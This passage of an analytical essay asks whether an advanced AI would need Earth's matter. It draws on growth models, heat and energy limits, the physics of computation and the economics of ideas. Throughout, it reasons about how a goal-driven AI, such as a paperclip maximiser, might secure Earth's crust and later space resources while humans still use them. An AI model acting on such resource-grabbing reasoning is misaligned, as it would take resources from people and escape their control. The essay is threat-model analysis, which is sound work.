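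Much of this disagreement is about whether automation will ever be complete. Trammell and Korinek, economists themselves, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if research stayed in human hands. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". I think that's right, since his tables don't show whether full automation will happen. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, reported no decisive evidence of it as of July 2026.

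### Why ore would not stop it early on

Mining makes up about 1% of US output, so growth would slow only a little even if mining became several times as expensive. In Part 1, Binder looks at individual metals and sees no geological limit on iron or aluminium at any plausible scale, because both are so common.

Copper would be harder to supply. Miners now work ore that is about 0.5% copper. In an economy ten times as large, they would be working ore of about 0.15%, which would require roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1%, most of the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it would take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium motor is about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which most factories could accommodate.

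Binder expects only oil to run short. Building up four times today's capital with today's methods would largely exhaust it. At present costs, an economy that switched to electricity from solar panels and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

One commenter calculated that extracting gold and silver from common rock at today's rate of production would cost more than the whole economy produces. Electronics manufacturers use gold, so this could be a real nuisance for them, though they would use much less as the price rose.

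Binder's metal estimates stop at an economy ten times today's size, which is a little over three doublings. They are good evidence that a shortage of ore wouldn't prevent the first few years of rapid growth. The other 29 doublings to Earth's mass would depend on substitutes and on technology that nobody has developed yet.

### If energy were free

Energy is a tighter limit than ore. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder calculates a payback time for each industry, the time its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including what it supplies indirectly through other industries. The essential industry with the longest payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow. In an electrified economy running on today's solar panels, the payback time is 1.6 years for electricity, about 29 days for machine tools and about 19 days for steel.

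In the version of Binder's model that still runs on fossil fuels, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, which shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then become the limit, because growth means making more machines, which takes machines. Each of these industries quickly produces as much as went into building it, but they all need one another's products, and the delays add up.

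As with the baker's ovens, relieving one shortage soon exposes another. An AI at this stage would benefit greatly from more power stations and machine tools, but very little from another mountain of ore.

Energy production might also stop being the slowest part of growth. Binder sketches a solar power system designed to be replaced after one year, with panels of thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground. In about ten days, the panels could generate as much energy as was used to make them, the storage and 1,000 km of power lines. When he includes the factories, he estimates that energy production could double in ten days to a month. Nobody has built this, and it depends on a type of solar cell that no company yet makes at scale. If it worked, complicated products such as robots and chips, which need long supply chains, would probably limit growth instead. Binder says these are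 harder to reason about from basic physics.

### Heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy estimates the resulting temperature by setting the heat that comes in equal to the heat that goes out:

T = [(S + W) / σ]^(1/4) + 33

S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 240 watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface, and W is the waste heat per square metre. σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and 33 degrees is a rough allowance for the greenhouse effect. Today W is about 0.035, too small to matter much. Ten doublings of energy use would raise it to about 36 and warm the planet by roughly nine degrees. Fewer than four more doublings would bring the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water.

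Murphy finds that this would take just over 400 years at the historical growth rate. With one doubling a year, it would take 14 years. Balbi and Lingam (2024) also use simple theoretical models in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. They conclude that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years even if energy use grew by only about 1% a year, whether the energy came from sunlight or from fuels on the planet.

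Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, since they use light that would have arrived anyway. But they are usually darker than what they cover, so they absorb light that the ground would have reflected. If panels covered the whole planet and absorbed all the sunlight, Murphy's formula gives an average temperature of 38°C, compared with about 15°C now. Any further energy would have to come from fuel or from sunlight collected in space and beamed down, and both would add heat.

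The heat would also make the machines work less well, because chips and motors are harder to cool in hot surroundings. Heat would limit industry on Earth long before a shortage of matter did. If the mass of human-made objects grew in step with energy use, it would still be only about 1/330,000 of Earth's mass after 14 doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect energy to set the limit. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots that used as little power as a human body. At 70 kg each, these robots would weigh about six times as much as everything humans have built, or roughly a billionth of Earth's mass.

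### Why it would start on Earth

An AI that wanted to grow quickly would begin with Earth's crust, because the mines, power stations and factories are already here. Energy is not the main obstacle to leaving Earth. Lifting one kilogram from the ground out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, somewhat less than making a kilogram of aluminium. Rockets use far more than this minimum.

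Delay would be a bigger obstacle. If industry on Earth doubles every year, capital that spends two years travelling to the asteroid belt has to be worth four times as much on arrival to justify the trip. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to turn material from Mercury into working solar collectors. Industry on Earth could grow 32-fold in that time.

An AI that cared only about total growth would therefore keep nearly everything on Earth as long as factories multiplied faster here than they could in space, and send a larger expedition later. It would move once factories could multiply faster in space, either because heat, poor ores or a lack of sites had slowed industry on Earth, or because it had designed compact factories that could copy themselves using asteroid rock. Energy use would have to double 44 times to grow from today's level to the Sun's full output. The sunlight that reaches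 Earth could power at most about 13 of those doublings, and the other 31 would need collectors in space.

Timing is a problem for the abundance argument. During the first years of rapid growth, nearly all the matter and energy an AI could use would be on Earth, where humans are using it too. The far larger supply in space would become useful only later, and how much later depends on machines that don't exist yet.

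Competition could make the move into space happen sooner. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the problems that very rapid progress could cause. An AI or a government that expected a rival to claim the best asteroids might send its first factories while it could still grow faster on Earth. Those factories could be small. A 1,000-tonne seed factory would have about a billionth of the mass of everything humans have built, but if it doubled every year, it would match today's total in 30 years.

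## What more matter does for a computer

An AI that had captured most of the Sun's light could still turn the leftover planets into computers. The gain would depend on the task. Ten times as much matter could store ten times as much information, but it would add much less to the ordinary computing that sunlight can power, and it would not speed up a calculation whose steps have to follow one another.

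### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Computers constantly overwrite old results to make room for new ones. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this has an unavoidable energy cost. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 either way. But the basic laws of physics never merge two states into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least possible amount is

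E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature of whatever takes up the heat. At 300 K, a warm day on Earth, erasing one bit costs at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would therefore pay for about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. The mass of the machine doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives a similar figure, about 10⁴⁷, for a structure at 290 K that captures sunlight with 90% efficiency.

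Today's chips are far from this limit. Laughlin, Adams and colleagues estimated that computers could become more than ten million times as efficient, according to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021). That would increase computing as much as 23 doublings of the power supply, and an AI could achieve it through better designs, without mining anything.

More matter lets the AI build more solar collectors, and until they catch all the sunlight, doubling the collectors doubles the power. After that, more matter can help by keeping the computer cool. A swarm of thin film at Mercury's distance from the Sun would take about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. It would run at around 630 K and could perform about half as many bit erasures as a swarm at 300 K. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so cooling the swarm to 300 K would take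 20 times as much film.

In general, doubling the number of erasures requires halving the temperature, which takes 16 times the radiating area. Wright notes in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) that larger, cooler spheres extract more useful energy from starlight and need less of it per computation. Even so, he finds strongly diminishing returns. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), he concludes that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere.

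### The limits for one kilogram

Landauer's formula limits how many bits a computer can erase, but not how many operations it can perform. The physicist Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, looked for the fastest computer that physics would allow with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Each operation has to move some part of the machine into a clearly different state, and in quantum mechanics the minimum time for this is inversely proportional to the energy available. A machine with total energy E can therefore perform at most

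2E / πħ

operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. The most energy that a kilogram could supply is its entire mass-energy, mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. This gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The operations don't have to use up the energy, but it has to be present. Splitting it among more processors makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged.

Memory depends on how many different states the machine can be in, which physicists measure as its entropy. Lloyd estimates a maximum of about 2 × 10³¹ bits for the one-kilogram computer. To reach it, the computer would have to turn all its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees, a state he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one in ten billion operations went wrong, correcting the errors would require the machine to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces.

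Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more useful here. If every atom stored one bit and changed it as fast as normal electromagnetic forces allow, a kilogram could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. A computer of 13,000 tonnes, only slightly more than the servers in a gigawatt data centre weigh today, could then perform 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ operations a second. If each operation erased a bit at 300 K, this would use the Sun's entire power output. But every kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts and vaporise at once, so most of the matter in a practical machine would have to go into spreading out the heat.

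### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid most of the energy loss Landauer identified by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. For example, if it replaces 3 and 5 with their sum, 8, it can't recover the original numbers, but if it also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5 by subtraction. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that computers could do any calculation this way. The machine saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps until the memory is back in its original state. This method, called reversible computing, requires extra memory and time.

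A computer still loses some energy. Correcting an error is an erasure, because it turns several possible wrong states into one right state, and so is clearing memory for new results. Driving a computation forward at a finite speed also wastes energy, much as friction does. This waste per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes, as Bennett, Hanson and Riedel explain in an appendix to *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), which is discussed below.

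This makes extra hardware valuable again. Suppose an AI builds four times as many processors and runs each at half speed. It gets twice as many operations a second, each of which wastes half as much energy, so the total power stays the same. With N processors and a power supply P, the number of operations a second grows as

√(N × P)

until the processors run so slowly that correcting errors costs as much as the friction. Beyond that point, each extra processor would cost more energy in corrections than it saved. An AI with ordinary computers might therefore have little use for another planet while one with reversible computers could do a lot with it.

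### Planet-sized computers and nested shells

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, sketches several enormous computers. People call the planet-sized kind "Jupiter brains", although his example, Zeus, would be smaller than Jupiter. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 km in radius, with 1.8 times the mass of Earth. It would use reversible circuits at 4 K, just above the temperature of deep space. At that temperature its surface could radiate only 10 billion watts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, which would limit it to 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second. Sandberg estimates that Zeus could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, and at that rate it could erase only about one bit for every 40 million billion operations. He names the supply of carbon, the strength of diamond and the need for cooling as the main limits on Zeus.

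Heat is such a problem because a larger ball has more volume for each square metre of surface. In the later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculates how big a solid computer could be if it cooled only by radiating from its surface at 3,600 K, around the melting point of the toughest materials. A computer that gave off as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could have a radius of at most 2 km. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, the limit would be 29 cm. Pipes and large radiators would allow bigger machines, but they take up space. He concludes that "building a Jupiter-sized computer is tough" and that asteroid-sized ones would be far easier.

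His second design, Uranos, is a swarm of computers and solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun, built from nearly all the heavier elements in the planets. He says the supplies of matter and solar energy would limit it, and estimates 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures a second. He assumes that the swarm turns 30% of sunlight into useful energy, but mistakenly uses a power of 3 × 10²⁵ watts, which is about 8% of the Sun's output. At 30%, the swarm could make about 3 × 10⁴⁶ erasures a second, roughly a hundred trillion times as many as Zeus.

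Robert Bradbury thought Jupiter brains were obsolete, because one would melt if it used all of a star's power and would waste energy pumping coolant. *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) proposed an alternative, the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. This is a set of shells around a star, each made of many orbiting computers. The innermost shell runs on sunlight, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Bradbury expected this to use 80–90% of the star's energy, compared with about 30% for a single shell. In a longer paper, Bradbury (1999) described such machines as consuming a star's entire output and all the useful building material around it.

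In another message, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury (1999) wrote that computers were probably a very small part of the mass of that material compared with the radiators and cooling fluid. He also suspected that some shells would run short of particular elements, such as the gallium and arsenic in certain chips. He was answering objections from Wei Dai, who thought that computing and erasing should happen in different places, with a cold core sending its unwanted bits away to be erased.

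Wright (2023) raises a more basic objection to the nested design, finding that nesting shells has little or no advantage for computing. An ideal engine that takes in sunlight and gives off heat at 50 K already extracts all the useful energy that a chain of engines between the same temperatures could. The inner shells would also have to erase their bits at higher temperatures, which takes more energy. Bradbury's 30% figure raises a fair concern about inefficient collectors, but an AI could improve the collectors instead of building more shells.

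### How delay divides a large machine

Light takes almost half a second to cross Jupiter. A processor running a billion steps a second would complete about 470 million of them before it received a signal from the far side. Sandberg measures this delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a machine by the time one step takes. The ratio is about 1 for the human brain, about 40 billion for Zeus, and nearly a million billion for Uranos. In Uranos, an average message between distant parts would take 11 minutes.

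A mind that has to act as a whole therefore has a maximum size. Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be about 30,000 km across, less than a quarter of Jupiter's diameter. If the same mind ran a million times as fast, the limit would be 30 metres. A larger mind would have to run more slowly or let its parts work without waiting for one another.

He sees a partial solution in the brain, where fast local systems handle most of perception and movement while slower ones coordinate them. A planet-sized machine could have many more such levels, but its fastest thinking would still happen in small regions, so it would work more like a civilisation than a single very quick thinker.

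Many tasks suit such a machine. An AI could run a billion copies of itself on separate problems, or test a billion possible molecules at once. Storage can also be split up, as long as the AI can wait for distant records. Other tasks, such as repeatedly scrambling a number and feeding the result back in, have to run in sequence because each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors would sit idle during these tasks.

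Most large tasks are a mixture of the two, and a standard formula called Amdahl's law gives the result. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence and the rest splits perfectly among N processors, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s, the share of the work that must be done in sequence, is 1%, a thousand processors finish a task about 91 times as fast as one. The speedup can't exceed 100 times, however many processors are added. An AI with many separate tasks could still use extra processors to work on more of them at once.

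Even a search that can be divided perfectly among many computers may gain little from more matter. Suppose an AI wants the best design among all combinations of yes-or-no choices, and has no better method than trying every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work, so a million times as much computing would let it consider only about 20 more choices. A cleverer search might do much better, but whether more computing would help an AI find one is a separate question.

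### Saving matter for a colder universe

The limits so far assume that an AI wants its computing done soon. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, ask what a more patient civilisation would do. To explain why we see no aliens, they suggest that most are aestivating, which means sleeping through a season that is too warm.

Their argument is as follows:

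1. Nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and the amount of computing is a good measure of how far a civilisation could achieve them.
2. Even reversible computers have to erase some bits, to correct errors and create new memory.
3. By Landauer's formula, each erasure costs less energy in colder surroundings.
4. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K, and over 1.4 trillion years it will cool to a final temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K.
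5. A civilisation that can pause itself has little reason to mind the wait.
6. It should therefore secure its matter and energy early, then save them until one joule pays for up to 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

Under this hypothesis, a civilisation could want matter it had no use for yet. The paper predicts that we should see something strongly suppressing the natural processes that waste useful resources.

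Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reject the third step as a reason to wait. They argue that the basic resource is negentropy, the difference between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of information at any temperature. For example, an engine running between a hot rock and a cold rock can power erasures and put the resulting disorder into the cold rock until both reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends only on the rocks, so waiting for the sky to get colder doesn't increase it.

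Waiting would help only after the civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference. Even then, it could build an insulated container from spare matter, trap some of today's background radiation inside, and use that as a new store. Bennett and colleagues call this an additional incentive to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including otherwise inert matter.

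Sandberg confirmed that his critics had summarised his argument fairly. Their objection seems right for our present universe, which is full of hot stars and cold gas. However, they warn that their model of the background radiation is crude and that a better one could undermine both sides. The dispute is about when to compute, but both papers give a patient civilisation a reason to secure matter early.

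### Which work still needs matter

The table shows what an AI that already uses all the Sun's light would gain from more matter, assuming it puts that matter into memory for storage, slower processors for reversible computing, and radiators for ordinary computing.

| Kind of work | With ten times the matter | With Earth added to Mercury, Venus and Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 10 times as much | 2 times as much |
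| Reversible computing that splits well | 3.2 times as much | 1.4 times as much |
| Ordinary computing that splits well | 1.8 times as much | 1.2 times as much |
| A calculation that must run in sequence | no faster | no faster |

Storage is by far the strongest reason for a computer to need more matter, but an AI would have to store an enormous amount of data before it needed much. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec estimates that fewer than 10¹⁵ bits could encode the equivalent of a human brain. At ten atoms per bit, one kilogram of matter could hold about a billion such encodings, and the asteroid belt could hold more than 10³⁰.

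Jupiter contains at least 18 Earth masses of heavy elements on most estimates. If the AI could use those too, adding Earth would increase its storage by at most about 5% and its ordinary computing by about 1%.

An AI with its own fusion reactors could also use hydrogen from the giant planets as fuel. It would no longer depend on the Sun's output, and could double its power by burning hydrogen twice as fast. Ordinary computing would then grow almost in proportion to the fuel supply, as long as the AI built enough radiators to get rid of the heat.

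## Whether ideas would be the scarce input

An AI could not use spare planets until it had designs for the machines to build there. Argument C relies on this in its second premise, which is that an advanced AI would run short of ideas, or of goals worth using matter for, before it ran short of matter. Decades of economic research on the supply of ideas give the premise some support. But finding ideas takes computers, laboratories and practice, so an AI short of ideas might want more matter for the search.

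### What an idea does

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, traced economic growth to better "instructions for mixing together raw materials", while the materials themselves have not changed. A century earlier, the only visual use of iron oxide was as a pigment. By 1990, people were coating plastic tape with it to store films.

His main example is the design of a hard disk. Suppose engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 of them a year. To make twice as many, the company needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it doesn't need to design the drive again. Like the baker's recipe, the design isn't used up, and Romer calls such inputs "nonrival". If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours and produced a 30-megabyte drive instead, two factories would make three times as much storage as one factory making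 the 20-megabyte drive.

Romer contrasts designs with skills. A person who can add can't be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. This contrast largely disappears with AI, because an AI's skills are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, although each copy needs a computer to run on.

The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that human ingenuity turns useless matter into resources, and that people respond to shortages by finding substitutes. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over ten years, after adjusting for inflation, and all five did. The bet was a fairly weak test of Simon's argument, because he would often have lost with other starting years.

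The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that anything the laws of physics allow is achievable with the right knowledge. In a 2005 talk he imagined a cube of intergalactic space as big as the Solar System, which would hold a little over a million tonnes of matter, mostly hydrogen. He thought this was enough for a space station full of scientists, if they knew how to turn hydrogen into heavier elements.

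The asteroid belt has about two trillion times as much matter as Deutsch's cube. If he is right, an AI with enough knowledge could do a great deal without touching Earth. But knowledge also makes matter more valuable. Iron ore was only red rock until people learned to smelt it. An AI that worked out how to make computers from ordinary rock would have a use for all the rock it could reach, including the rock under our cities.

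### Why ideas get harder to find

Romer also wrote down how existing knowledge helps to produce more of it:

Ȧ = δ × H × A

Here A is the stock of designs, Ȧ is the number of new designs per year, H is the amount of skilled work that goes into research, and δ measures how productive that work is. A appears on the right because an engineer today can build on everything earlier engineers learned. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δH, so a constant number of researchers would keep knowledge growing exponentially for ever. Romer acknowledged that he had assumed this result. He wrote that whether research opportunities were "petering out" was an empirical question that his theory couldn't settle.

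Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tried to settle this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by comparing productivity growth with research effort. They estimated research effort for the whole US economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the pay of skilled workers. In the 2017 working-paper version, this effort rises 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while productivity growth falls somewhat. The growth each researcher produces therefore falls by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

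Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity had declined for most of the crops, medical treatments and companies they examined.

To describe the decline, they modify Romer's equation:

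growth rate of A = α × S / A^β

S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 2^β times as many researchers. The estimate of β is 0.2 for chips, so a doubling of chip density raises the number of researchers needed by about 15%. For the whole economy the estimate is 3.4, so a doubling of productivity raises the number needed more than tenfold.

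Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research, questions why a constant team should be expected to keep producing constant exponential growth. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density. If we count transistors rather than percentages, each researcher now adds more than a million times as much as one did in the early 1970s. This is a reasonable objection to saying that ideas have become "harder" to find. Whether an AI would run short of ideas therefore depends partly on whether its goal rewards fixed or proportional improvements.

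In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones. In his model, new ideas are combinations of old ones, much as new plant varieties come from crossing existing ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on such models, recounts his example of Edison, who tried thousands of materials as light bulb filaments. The number of combinations grows quickly, since a hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make almost 500,000.

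More matter would help an AI test more mixtures, but not all of them, because each extra possible ingredient doubles the number of mixtures, just as each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible designs. Even if checking a mixture took only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at 300 K, the Sun's entire output for a year would be enough to check all the mixtures of only about 181 ingredients. An AI would need good judgment about which mixtures to try, and nobody knows how much extra computing would improve that judgment.

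### How far matter can stand in for ideas

Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high value means that plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. A low value means that the scarce input holds everything back. With equal weights on matter M and ideas A, a standard formula for output is

Y = [½M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½A^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

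At σ = 0.5, this simplifies to 2/(1/M + 1/A), and as σ approaches 1, it becomes √(M × A). If M, A and Y all start at 1 and only matter increases, output grows as follows.

| Elasticity | Output with twice the matter | With ten times the matter | With a billion times the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 250 million |

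At an elasticity of 0.5, a billion times as much matter only doubles output, and most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase. At an elasticity of 1, output rises about 32,000-fold. But the four cases hardly differ when matter only doubles, so we can learn little about the effect of a billionfold increase from measurements of an economy that has only seen small changes.

The gain in output also depends on w, the weight on matter. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited matter multiplies output by 1/(1 − w). If we used mining's 1% share of US output as the weight, free and unlimited ore would make the economy about 1% larger.

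Computing power is an input that has already become far more plentiful. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. Jones, who also worked on the study of declining research productivity, argues that people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

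However, Romer's factory is a serious problem for anyone who uses this formula to argue that matter would be of little use. With the design fixed, two factories and twice the workers make twice as many drives. In his notation,

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

where X includes every input that can't be in two places at once. For a fully automated economy, all of these inputs would be machines, materials and energy. A billion times as much of all of them would produce a billion times as many drives, without a single new idea.

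The calculation that applies depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI already has a factory design that can copy itself, it needs little more than matter and energy. If the goal is to prove one difficult theorem, a billion copies of an inadequate method may be no better than one. Argument C is therefore much stronger for goals that depend on the quality of a single result than for goals that depend on the number of copies.

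Even the paperclip maker would need some ideas before it could expand, such as a design for a factory that builds itself from asteroid rock. Asteroids would be almost worthless to it until it had such a design, after which each additional asteroid would be worth about as much as the last. A shortage of ideas might delay its demand for matter by years or centuries, but would not permanently reduce it.

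### Ideas take matter too

An AI could run more researchers by building more computers. In the equation from Bloom and colleagues, if the number of researchers, S, grows at a constant rate, the doubling time for technology eventually equals β times the doubling time for researchers. If an automated economy doubled the number of AI researchers every year, economy-wide productivity would double every 3.4 years. Chip density would double about every ten weeks, if it still had room to improve.

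The same equation implies that a billion times as many researchers would eventually raise economy-wide productivity about 440-fold. So using more matter to build AI researchers could produce more ideas, though productivity would grow far less than the number of researchers. These figures assume that AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns as human ones, and that so many of them would not get in each other's way.

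Researchers also need equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training, mostly to find better methods. The paper lists computing as a possible bottleneck, because AI researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for hardware to try out their ideas. Attempts to measure how well more researchers could substitute for more experiments have been inconclusive.

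Energy is another input to research and production. *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth* (Naudé, 2026) calls the absence of energy from innovation-based accounts of growth "a glaring gap".

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, asked in 2020 whether a civilisation might get stuck on Earth because it lacked the technology to reach more resources, and the resources to develop that technology. He used experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it people have ever made. Each time total production to date doubles, the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage. If that percentage is L, the cost after n doublings is

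original cost × (1 − L)^n

Workers and engineers gain this knowledge by making things, which uses materials. In a comparison of 62 technologies, experience curves, which relate a technology's cost to how much of it has been made, forecast costs slightly better than several other simple rules.

Shulman then estimated how much practice Earth could support. The world economy's total output so far equals less than a century of output at today's rate, so another million years at that rate would increase the total more than ten-thousandfold. Heavy use of solar power could also raise energy use on Earth about a thousandfold. If output rose in proportion to energy use and stayed at that level for the million years, the total would grow about ten-millionfold, or 23 doublings.

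The result depends heavily on the learning rate, L. Over 23 doublings, a 10% rate cuts a product's cost by a factor of about 11, a 20% rate by about 170, and a 50% rate by 8 million. Shulman says information technology has come close to 50% and energy technologies have done substantially worse. Launching a kilogram into space cost around $1,000 when he wrote, and he considers a hundredfold reduction plausible. Over 23 doublings, a 20% rate would achieve that, but a 10% rate would not. Rocket makers' cumulative output could also double many more times than the whole economy's, because they have made so little so far.

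Shulman concludes that Earth has far more resources than we would need to colonise the Solar System, and that doing so would give us access to the Sun's full energy output. He supports this extrapolation with examples from biology, which show that better machines are possible even if we don't yet know how to build them. Algae can capture as much energy as went into growing them within hours or days, while solar panels take months or years. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, compared with 400 for a leading AI chip of 2020.

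He acknowledges that the error bars are very large. The causation may also run the other way, because a product that gets cheaper sells more. And experience curves only apply to products that somebody already makes, whereas nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from asteroid rock. Even extensive practice with ordinary factories doesn't guarantee that anyone will work out how to design one. Still, Shulman's argument only requires terrestrial technology to become good enough for a first foothold in space, which is a much lower standard than a Dyson swarm.

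*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, is about this uncertainty. Epoch observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies would be. It suggests picking one technology, stating what the AI researchers can do, and estimating the time and resources they would need. Binder's work on a solar power system was the only public example Epoch could think of with explicit assumptions about AI.

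Engineers have occasionally used basic physics to predict a technology correctly. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch cites such predictions, and admits that it chose ones that came true, but it considers the fruit flies that Davidson and Hadshar used as a guide to be weak evidence on their own. How quickly flies breed doesn't show that an AI could design machines that multiply at that rate.

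### What AI research shows so far

AI systems were already finding new results in mathematics in 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to propose changes to computer programs, scored the results automatically, and kept the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 required. Google tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

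These problems suit an AI because a computer can check answers quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help research most where ideas are easy to check, and less where researchers must run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea is good.

In open-ended research, an idea can look better than it is. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang asked 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned projects, some proposed by experts and others by a language model from 2024. Each project took more than 100 hours. Reviewers rated the model's ideas higher than the experts' ideas before the work began, but the ratings of the model's ideas fell much further once it was finished. Current models are far better, so the result is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but it illustrates Weitzman's distinction between having ideas and turning them into something that works.

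Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, studied the variety of ideas rather than their individual quality. They took 11,683 published papers and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave summaries of those works to nine language models and asked each model for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ones.

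The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Chen and colleagues asked them to find gaps across a set of papers, which practically invites them to connect those papers. The study also compared the models' first answers with human ideas from finished, published work. Many of the models' ideas were good individually. On the study's automatic ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more specific than the human authors about the obstacle to be overcome. None of the nine models is among the strongest of autumn 2026.

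Other studies also find less variety. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, report that language models can match people on novelty and quality, but that separate sessions with a model produce less varied ideas than separate people do. *IDEAFix* (2026) finds that models from different companies also converge on similar ideas. If this remained true of much more advanced AI, a billion copies of one system would contribute far less than a billion independent researchers, and extra hardware would yield fewer ideas than the calculation above suggests. But engineers may be able to fix this. Deng and colleagues propose ways to prompt for greater variety, and an AI could train copies of itself differently.

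An AI might also improve the AI that does the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. In their basic model, the condition is

a + b × c > 1

where a is the percentage change in the pace of algorithmic progress when existing algorithms are 1% better, b is the change in that pace when AI is 1% more capable, and c is how much 1% better algorithms raise the AI's capability. Diminishing returns make a smaller. The product b × c is the strength of the loop through AI itself.

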